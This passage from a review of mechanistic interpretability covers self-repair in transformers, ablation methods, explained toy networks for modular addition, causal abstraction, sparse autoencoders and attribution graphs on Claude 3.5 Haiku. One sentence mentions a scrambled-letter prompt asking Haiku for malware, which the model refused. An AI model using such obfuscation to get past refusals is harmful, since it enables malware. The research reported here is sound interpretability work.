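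They did test whether a layer responds to the one before it, by scaling the earlier layer's addition from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposing effect grew almost linearly with the size of that addition. When they removed the addition, the next layer in some cases pushed in the same direction as the missing addition, most strongly in the early layers.

So one part of a network can affect the next without having much effect on the output. A full account of the next layer's activations would have to include the first part's effect, but an account of the final token might not need to.

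Correction between neighbours cannot be the only source of self-repair, since Patrawala and colleagues did not find such correction in GPT-2, the family in which Wang and colleagues found backup heads. Patrawala's group suggests that dropout may explain why it is absent there and in Microsoft's Phi models. If that is right, dropout is associated with less of this correction, whereas one would expect more if dropout explained every kind of compensation.

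### Removing parts together

If several parts can do the same job, removing one may leave the output the same, but removing all of them should change it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews evidence that such redundancy is common. In 2019, Michel and colleagues removed each of the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT in turn and found that most contributed little. Kadem and Zheng point out that a common way of testing explanations assumes that removing one part has the same effect whether or not another is present. This is false for redundant parts, so there may be no single answer to how important a part is.

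In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could remove any one of the 11 MLPs after the first and the model still did well on the task with the names. When they removed all 11, it could no longer do the task. Testing the MLPs only one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that none of the 11 matters for the task.

This result shows that the task depends on the MLPs as a group, but not that they were backups for one another. Each might make a small contribution of its own, like the small terms in the sum of 1,000, so that removing any one of them has little effect but removing all of them has a large one. To tell which is true, researchers would have to remove pairs and larger groups and check whether the drops in performance add up. If removing either of two MLPs alone lowers performance by 0.1 points and removing both lowers it by 0.2, neither was a backup for the other. If removing both lowers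 it by 2 points, at least one probably was.

Path patching gives more specific information than removing a part together with its backups, because it keeps particular backups from responding. Holding the backups fixed shows what the part contributed to this run, while removing them too shows whether anything else could have produced the same output. To explain why the model answered "Mary" on one occasion, we usually want to know what the part contributed.

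McGrath and colleagues left open whether layer 20, when it takes over from layer 18, restores only the score of the top token or also information that other layers would have taken from layer 18. The other attention layers hardly changed their effect on the score, which could mean that they never used that information or that layer 20 replaced it. Telling these explanations apart would require ablating both layers together and measuring the effects of the others.

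### When the intervention does the damage

A sceptic could reply that none of these experiments shows how a network normally works. An ablation may put the network into a state it would never enter by itself, and what happens next may be a reaction to the damage. For example, the backup heads do not copy the name in ordinary runs on this task, so one might doubt that backup is their function, even if they copy the name after an ablation.

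How serious this problem is depends partly on the replacement value. Suppose a unit u has the value 9 when a feature is absent and 11 when it is present, and the two cases are equally common. A later unit subtracts 10, so its result is −1 or 1. Researchers who want to remove the information in u have three common options.

| Replacement for u | Value | Later result | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
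| Zero | 0 | −10 | The value is far outside the normal range |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | The average may never occur either |
| Resampled from another input | 9 or 11 | −1 or 1 | It may not fit the other activations, and results vary with the choice of input |

Suppose another part of the network then adds 3 to the later result, and the label is 1 if the total is above zero. The total is 2 when u is 9 and 4 when u is 11, so the label is 1 either way, and the feature doesn't affect it. But if a researcher sets u to zero, the total is −7 and the label changes to 0. She would conclude that the network had used the feature, but the label changed only because she gave u a value it never otherwise has.

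Wang and colleagues avoided setting heads to zero because later parts may rely on a head's average activation as a fixed background, and because zeroing gave noisy results. They instead used average activations from sentences with the same grammar but three different names, so that the ablation would remove only the information about who received the drink. Mueller also considers zero an unprincipled choice, except for units whose normal resting value is zero.

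Serrano and Smith had a similar worry, so they scaled up the remaining attention weights. Otherwise, removing a sentence would have shrunk the average towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. They still had to use a list of zeros when they removed the last remaining vector. The output layer gives some label even to a list of zeros, and if that was the document's original label, no removal could change it. They left such documents out of their analysis.

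Resampling gives each part a value that it has on some input, but the combination can still be one that no input produces. McGrath and colleagues, for example, took one layer's output from a different prompt and kept everything before that layer from the prompt about Honus Wagner. Their results also varied substantially with the replacement prompt, so they averaged over 15 of them.

Freezing later parts also puts the network in a state it would never enter on its own. In path patching, the other heads keep the activations they had when the name movers were working normally, even though a name mover has changed. The result is still a true answer to a what-if question about the network. It is also less likely to be an artefact of extreme numbers, because the replacement value and the frozen values all come from real sentences.

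The best evidence that compensation is more than a reaction to damage comes from small changes. Patrawala and colleagues changed a layer's addition in steps of a tenth of its normal size, and the next layer's opposition changed steadily with it. If later layers reacted only to serious damage, we would expect no response to a slight change and a sudden one past some threshold. Together with the corrections they saw in untouched runs, the steady response makes it likely that layers routinely adjust to what earlier layers have written. Patrawala and colleagues are more cautious about the results of removing the addition completely. They say this puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use, and the compensation they saw there may have a different cause.

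A natural next test of the backup heads would be to look for ordinary sentences in which the name movers happen to contribute little, and check whether the backups are active there. If they are, they belong in an account of how the model normally completes such sentences. If they are active only after an ablation, an explanation of the model's ordinary answers can leave them out.

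## Small networks explained almost completely

Grimsley's general claim covers every deep network, so one fully explained network would refute it. The most promising candidates are small transformers trained to do arithmetic. We know the right answers in these tasks, so we can concentrate on how the network computes them.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. This means subtracting 113 from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer the others correctly too. The network has one attention layer with four heads, one block of 512 ordinary units, and about 227,000 parameters.

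The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds two numbers by combining their angles. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is a frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The attention layer and the 512 units then combine the two numbers according to two standard identities:

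cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the output weights use a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network doesn't have to subtract 113, because adding 113 to a number rotates it by a whole number of full turns, back to the same place.

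With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 and 112/113 of a turn is almost a full circle. The network therefore adds the cosines for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

### How much the formula leaves out

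Nanda and colleagues compared this account with the network's weights and activations. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores. They also tried to describe each of the 512 units with a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. For 433 units, the expression explained more than 85% of the variance.

They then intervened on the network to check that it relied on these quantities. The table gives the loss, a penalty for assigning the right answer less than full probability. A perfect network has a loss of 0, and one that guesses at random among 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7. The "ten directions" are the patterns across the 512 units that the output weights use to get the sine and cosine for each frequency.

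| Intervention | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.4 × 10^-7 |
| Replace the 433 units with their expressions | 2.5 × 10^-7 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10^-7 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10^-7 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

The network does worse than guessing without the ten directions, so it clearly depends on them. It does slightly better than before with only those directions, which is good evidence that the rest isn't needed to get the answers right. But this improvement also shows that the formula is not exactly what the network computes, because the parts the formula leaves out slightly lower the probability the network gives the right answer. To explain an exact score, we would have to include those parts, and also the 79 units that no single frequency fits well.

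The parts of the network that the formula omits don't affect which answer the network gives. If the formula gave a wrong answer the highest score, the right one would have a probability of at most one half, so the loss for that pair would be at least 0.69. A single such mistake would make the average loss over the roughly 8,900 pairs held out of training at least 7 × 10^-5. When Nanda and colleagues computed the scores from the five cosines alone, the average loss on those pairs was 4.7 × 10^-8, over a thousand times lower. So the formula gave the right answer for every one of those pairs, and by the same reasoning so did the network.

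Later papers accept the explanation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the algorithm as completely understandable, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) says that researchers have fully reverse-engineered it. That seems right for the labels. Grimsley thinks explanation fails because a network has too many variables to keep track of and the value of each depends on the values of the others. Both are true of this network, which has 227,000 parameters, and Nanda and colleagues explained its answers anyway. Someone could defend Grimsley by replying that a network with one attention layer isn't deep, but his reasons don't depend on depth.

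Nanda and colleagues also partly explained why training produced this network. At first it memorised the training pairs and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly learned to answer new pairs, a pattern researchers call grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, they could measure how much the network relied on them at each stage. They found that the circular method formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while results on new pairs were still poor. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, a part of the training procedure that pushes weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. This explains why the network ended up with a general method, but not why it settled on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which presumably depended on the random starting values.

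### A different algorithm for the same task

Different networks can solve the same problem in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the method above, which they call the clock. One whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight learned a method they call the pizza.

The pizza method uses the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both make 8, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the line from the centre to 4, because 4 is half of 8. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which are easy to build from the max function because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The clock method requires multiplication,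 which attention makes easier.

Numbers on opposite sides of the circle cause trouble for the pizza. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The scores reflect this weakness:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the two methods apart by checking whether the score for the right answer depended on a − b. In the network with fixed attention, it did. When they reduced that network to one of its circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula for only 75%. With one circle, the network was right on 32.8% of pairs. The full network uses several circles, which are unreliable on different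 pairs.

Both kinds of network get every answer right, so nobody could tell from their answers which method either one used. The two explanations are of different networks, so both can be true. Zhong and colleagues' results show that explaining one network doesn't explain every network that learns the task. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. They left the other methods for future work.

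A network may also look more complicated than it is. Earlier studies of networks trained on modular multiplication found a mixture of all the frequencies, which suggested a much less understandable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, this was because researchers had analysed the networks in terms suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if we write each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. The paper used this form to analyse a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, and found only a few frequencies and clear groups of units. Failure to find a short explanation is therefore weak evidence that none exists, because researchers may have been looking for it in the wrong terms.

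### Turning an explanation into a proof

The ablations by Nanda and colleagues show that the cosine formula works on every possible input, since they tested them all. Strevens's stricter test requires the outcome to follow from the explanation whatever values the omitted factors take. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied a similar standard to an even simpler task. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no block of ordinary units, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

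In these networks, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the next smaller one and then copies the number with the most weight. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write proofs that a network is correct on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. For any part of the network that a proof leaves out, they assumed the worst possible effect on accuracy. A short proof that guarantees high accuracy would therefore show that the explanation contains nearly everything that matters.

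The table compares four of their 102 proof strategies. The third column gives a rough count of the quantities that the explanation doesn't specify and the proof must get from the network.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic steps | Quantities left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.92% |
| Treat the paths through the network separately | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
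| Also use the rule that larger numbers get more weight | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts of the network with cheap approximations | 2 million | 8,000 | 28.3% |

In the second and most impressive strategy, Gross and colleagues proved that if such a network is right on certain inputs containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. This made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

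The shorter proofs guaranteed much lower accuracy, although the networks' actual accuracy had not changed. One reason is that the attention rule is only approximately true. The pattern "larger numbers get more weight" is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern in the attention scores, but the weaker patterns remain. The other reason is that a proof must cover the case where the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless.

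We met the same difficulty with loose limits in networks with many layers. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why small errors fail to add up. If so, even some very simple networks may have no explanation that is both short and *provably* sufficient, which would limit explanation in Strevens's sense. But we could still have a short, true explanation, along with a long calculation confirming that the omitted parts never change the label. For a network that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63, this means running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which is easy, but the calculation soon becomes impossible for larger networks.

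Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees when the explanation matched the network more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to assess explanations found by other methods. A vague or mistaken explanation should produce a weak guarantee, and one that leaves most of the network's computation unexplained should produce a long proof.

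### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

Most networks are too complicated for proofs like these, so researchers need another way to check whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. One approach, causal abstraction, maps a network to a simpler causal model so that interventions on the two have matching effects. Stanford AI Lab illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think the network adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal, then adds the third.

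Given 1, 3 and 5, this algorithm gets a subtotal of 4 and a total of 9. Given 4, 5 and 6, its subtotal is 9. If we run it on 1, 3 and 5 again but replace the subtotal with the 9 from the second run, the total becomes 9 + 5 = 14. To test whether a hidden unit in the network holds the subtotal, we run the network on 1, 3 and 5, replace the unit's activation with the one it had on 4, 5 and 6, and check whether the network outputs 14. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, which is a form of activation patching. If the result matches the algorithm's for every pair of inputs, the unit plays the role of the subtotal.

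The test can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers. A network that added the *last* two numbers first would have a subtotal of 8 on the first input and 11 on the second. Replacing the 8 with the 11 would give 1 + 11 = 12 instead of 14. One might therefore expect interchange interventions to identify the one algorithm that a network uses.

### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

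In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation on networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example network computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units each and 18 weights.

To explain the network, they first searched for circuits by deleting different parts of it and checking whether the remaining part still got every answer right. They found 85. They then tried to interpret each circuit by treating its units as logic gates such as "and" and "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

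The second search started with an algorithm and looked for units that could perform its steps. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, but both could be matched to the network in ways that passed every interchange test, and there were 159 such matches in total. So even with interventions, they could not single out one algorithm or one place in the network where it was carried out.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Choosing the simplest explanation did not settle which one to accept. Méloux and colleagues question whether we should reject an explanation just because it uses one more unit than a quite different one.

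Some circuits reproduce every label a network gives but misrepresent what causes those labels. Suppose we delete the connection from a to b in the small network with two units, so that b is max(0, x2) instead of max(0, x2 − a). The trimmed network gives the same label as the original on all four binary inputs, so it counts as a perfect circuit. But on the input (1, 1), b is 0 in the original network and 1 in the trimmed one. If we then set a to 0 and hold b fixed, the original gives label 0 and the trimmed network gives label 1. The circuit therefore misrepresents a case of preemption as overdetermination.

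An explanation should therefore predict the effects of changing units in the circuit, and changing units outside it should not affect the behaviour being explained. The first search by Méloux and colleagues checked only the outputs, so tests like these might eliminate many of its 45,543 explanations. They are less likely to eliminate the 159 from the second search, which had already passed interchange tests. But Méloux and colleagues point out that interchange tests are weaker than the full definition of causal abstraction. The definition requires an account of every state of the network, while an interchange test can ignore any unit that has no role in the algorithm.

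### When the translation does the work

A network may spread the subtotal, like any feature, across many units, so researchers often look for a mathematical translation that recovers it from all the activations in a layer. They change the subtotal in the translated version, then convert the result back into activations. Most researchers allow only linear translations, which can do little more than rotate the list of activations.

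Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the interchange test is empty. Under five assumptions, there is always a translation that makes a network match *any* algorithm for its task:

- It is possible to list all the inputs one after another, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input gets lost.
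- In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the steps of the algorithm in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Roughly speaking, the second assumption lets the translation recover the input, and the third lets it set activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The translation can then carry out the algorithm by itself. Similarly, an elaborate enough codebook could "decode" a shopping list into a sonnet, but the sonnet would come from the codebook.

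Experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task like the Mary and John one that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. They trained flexible translations to match the models to a simple algorithm that notes the order of the names and then uses it to choose the answer. The match was perfect even for models with random parameters, which had learned nothing and do not meet the fifth assumption. A linear translation came close to a perfect match only after the 410-million-parameter model had been trained.

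Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem shows only that a perfect translation exists. That translation might be impossible to learn from a limited number of examples, or it might fail on new inputs. This caveat does not remove the worry, because the translations for the untrained language models worked on sentences kept out of training.

The theorem no longer applies if researchers use only linear translations. But networks seem to store some information in non-linear ways, and a linear translation would miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be. A reasonable safeguard is to try the same kind of translation on an untrained network. If it finds the algorithm there too, we learn very little from its success on the trained network.

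The problem arises when researchers explain a network in terms of features or algorithms. If they explain it in terms of individual units, the activations are already the variables, so there is nothing to translate. The explanation of modular addition also seems fairly safe. Nanda and colleagues read the sines and cosines from the activations linearly, and they found the same frequencies in the weights, so the frequencies were not produced by the translation.

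### Whether several explanations can all be right

A network can have several explanations that don't conflict. We can say that the modular-addition network adds numbers by rotating around a circle, give the trigonometric formula, or list all its weights. These describe the same mechanism in increasing detail. Two circuits may also each be enough to produce the same answers, just as the ears or the tail alone is enough for the photograph to be labelled "cat".

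Some of the logic-gate interpretations may be compatible too. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if we count any activation above 0 as "on", but AND if we count only 2 as "on". Both descriptions are correct, but each leaves out some of the information in the activation. A better explanation would be that the unit counts how many inputs are 1.

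Méloux and colleagues would resist this way of reconciling the explanations. They deliberately fixed both the purpose of the explanations and how they could simplify the network, and they count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Such explanations do make different claims about how information flows through the network, but we can't tell from the number of explanations how many would disagree about the result of some further intervention. When two of them disagree, we can carry out the intervention and reject at least one. But it is hard to see what causal fact two explanations could disagree about if they agree about every possible intervention. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make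 the same predictions.

Many short descriptions of the "exclusive or" network pass the tests, so the results of Méloux and colleagues cast doubt on the common assumption that a network's weights implement a single algorithm. But the results don't support the claim that the network's outputs have no causal explanation, because its 18 weights and the rule for computing each unit still determine what it would do under any intervention.

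Suppose two auditors examine a lender's network, and each finds an algorithm that passes every test on past applications. One algorithm compares debt with income, and the other compares debt with the size of the loan. The two algorithms might still give different answers for the next applicant. The auditors would have to look for inputs or interventions on which the algorithms disagree, and until they found one, neither should claim to have *the* explanation.

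Having several explanations may do no harm if we only need one that predicts accurately enough for some purpose. Méloux and colleagues consider this pragmatic view as well as stricter tests. But someone who asks why they were refused a loan would have good reason to object if the lender could choose whichever explanation it preferred.

### From toy networks to larger ones

We can't infer from one explained network how many others we could explain, and modular addition is an unusually favourable case. The task has an elegant mathematical solution, the network does nothing else, and there are few enough inputs to check them all. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a great deal of manual effort. They also say larger models use more and larger circuits to solve harder problems.

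We should be just as careful about applying the discouraging results to larger networks. Méloux and colleagues took a step toward larger networks by training one with two layers of 128 units, followed by much smaller layers, to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't list every circuit in it, but they found 3,209 valid ones in the small final layers. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

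In the same paper, larger networks had more explanations, but networks that learned several logic tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks. This makes sense, because a network with more tasks to do has less spare capacity for redundant circuits. A large language model is both much larger than these networks and trained on a far wider range of tasks, and the toy experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

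## How much of a large language model current explanations cover

Nobody has explained a large language model as completely as Nanda and colleagues explained the network that adds numbers modulo 113. Researchers have explained parts of several language models, but how much of each model those explanations cover depends heavily on how we measure coverage.

### Measures of coverage

One measure is how closely the explanation reconstructs a layer's activations. Let x be the vector of activations on one token, and x̂ the explanation's approximation of it. Researchers average the squared distance between x and x̂ over many tokens and divide the average by the variance of x. The result is the *fraction of variance unexplained*, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an explanation that always gives the average activation.

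Researchers also measure how much the network's loss rises when they replace x with the approximation x̂ and run the later layers. They usually compare this with the rise when they ablate x completely. If the loss is normally 2, rises to 10 after the ablation and is 2.4 with x̂, then the explanation recovers (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2) = 95% of the loss.

Researchers can also use the explanation to predict what an intervention will do, then intervene and check the prediction. This test comes closest to Woodward's standard, which is that an explanation must let us answer what-if questions.

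An explanation can account for nearly all the variance in a layer's activations and still miss what matters to the output. Suppose a layer has two units. The first has an activation of 10 or −10, the second has an activation of 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. An explanation that gives the first activation exactly and always gives 0 for the second leaves only 1/101 of the variance, about 1%, unexplained. But if the network's label depends only on the sign of the second activation, this explanation doesn't help predict the label.

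The 95% in the other example is also less impressive than it sounds, because ablating a whole layer can do so much damage that even a poor approximation scores well by comparison. When the loss rises from 2 to 2.4, the probability the model gives to the right next token typically falls by a third.

Even perfect performance doesn't show that an explanation has the right parts, since the clock and pizza networks gave the same answers by different methods.

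### Sparse autoencoders

Single units are usually poor building blocks for explaining a language model, because one unit can contribute to many features. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations in terms of features, only a few of which are active at once. It works as follows:

1. An encoder multiplies x by a matrix of weights to get one number for each of m possible features. There are many more features than units.
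2. The autoencoder sets most of these numbers to zero. Some versions keep only the k largest, while others keep those above a learned threshold.
3. Each feature has a fixed direction, which is a vector of the same length as x. A decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results:

x̂ = c + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fm·dm.

Here f1 to fm are the feature activations, d1 to dm are their directions, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all the weights to bring x̂ closer to x, and some versions add a penalty for each active feature. People or language models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it.

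The autoencoder never reproduces x exactly, and researchers call the remaining error "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies these errors in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. One of the autoencoders in the study had about 16,000 features, and about 60 were active on a typical token. If the errors came only from features that the autoencoder was too small to learn, a larger autoencoder should remove them.

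Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error vector from x using a linear formula. The formula accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. They called this part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied most closely, with the number of active features held fixed, autoencoders with more features had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. Larger and smaller autoencoders also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

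The nonlinear error seems to be harder to describe in terms of features. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error, the one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but had almost no effect on the nonlinear part. The nonlinear error also affects the model's performance, since leaving it out raised the loss by roughly as much as the error's size would suggest.

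Making autoencoders larger may therefore never remove this part of the error, but the error shrank when more features could be active at once. In the extreme case, an autoencoder with two features for each unit, one for positive activations and one for negative, would reproduce every activation exactly but be no easier to understand than the units themselves. So the persistent error is a limit on how accurately a small number of active features can describe a layer.

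### Transcoders and replacement models

An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations represent, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder has a similar design, but it learns to predict the output of an MLP from the MLP's input, so its features can replace the MLP's units.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing*. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They call a model with all its MLPs replaced by the transcoder a *replacement model*.

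The largest transcoders had an average reconstruction error of 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. When the 18-layer replacement model ran by itself, its most likely next token matched the original model's only half the time. This test left out the easiest tokens, which the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence. Errors also compound from layer to layer. If each of 17 layers had an independent 96% chance of leaving the final token unchanged, the token would stay the same through all of them only about half the time.

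Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a separate *local* replacement model for each prompt. They ran the original model on the prompt, recorded the gap between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction, and added this gap back as a constant, called an error term. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each earlier token, and the divisors the model uses to normalise the residual stream.

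The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features explain the output. Suppose an activation is 10 and the features account for 7, leaving an error term of 3. If we intervene so that the features account for only 5, the local replacement model keeps the error term at 3 and gives 8. In the original model, whatever produced that 3 might also have changed.

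Freezing the attention patterns and divisors makes the total input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the error terms. Each earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows between nodes. Error terms have arrows leading out but none leading in, because the method does not explain where they come from.

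### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to study Haiku. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence or first identified the state as Texas.

In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then both promoted "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" through a path that bypassed the Texas features.

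The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. They used a prompt about Oakland to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

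This is good evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the state, and it helps explain why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", but it is far from a full explanation. Lindsey and colleagues had grouped the features by hand under labels such as "Texas", and their summary left out most of the graph. They also suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation instead of zero. Ameisen and colleagues say that researchers often have to do this to change the output, and suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

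Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is a rough count of the prompts on which they learned something worthwhile, not the share of the model that they can explain. They say that even on those prompts they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's announcement for general readers was similarly careful, saying that the method helps explain "a part of what happens" when Claude responds.

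### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph can show what information an attention head moved but not why, because the attention patterns are frozen. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting step, in which a head uses the earlier "Aunt" to locate the word after it. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it picked option B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year.

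In some graphs, the error terms leave almost everything unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt written in scrambled letters, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. The prompt was very unlike ordinary text, so one would expect the transcoder to do badly on it.

A feature can also matter because it is *inactive*. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why Haiku gave a confident answer about a famous person may have to include that suppression. Attribution graphs normally show only active features, and finding the relevant inactive ones would mean searching through tens of millions.

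Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. This is fairly good, but rank correlation doesn't measure how large the effects are.

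A stricter test made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations more accurately but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects, so lower reconstruction error did not make them better explanations in every way.

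These comparisons may also make the method look slightly more accurate than it is. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another will almost certainly match the graph, because both calculations use the same fixed weights. Indirect effects, where a feature changes the output through several others, are the real test of the graph. Later parts of the original model may compensate for the change, as they do in self-repair.

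### Networks trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections.

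They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model had to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. To find a circuit, they deleted as many nodes as they could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A node is a single unit or one channel through which a layer reads or writes information, and they deleted it by fixing its activation at its average value. At the same overall level of performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones.

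Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuits were sufficient by fixing every node outside the circuit at its average, and the model still did the task. They tested whether the circuits were necessary by fixing only the nodes inside at their averages, and performance collapsed. These results support the claim that the circuits explain which token the model preferred. They don't show that a circuit reproduces the full model's exact probabilities, though Gao and colleagues could make circuits as accurate as they liked by including more connections.

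The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer computes one signal that is active on any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. The main components of this circuit have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so this explanation leaves out most of their connections.

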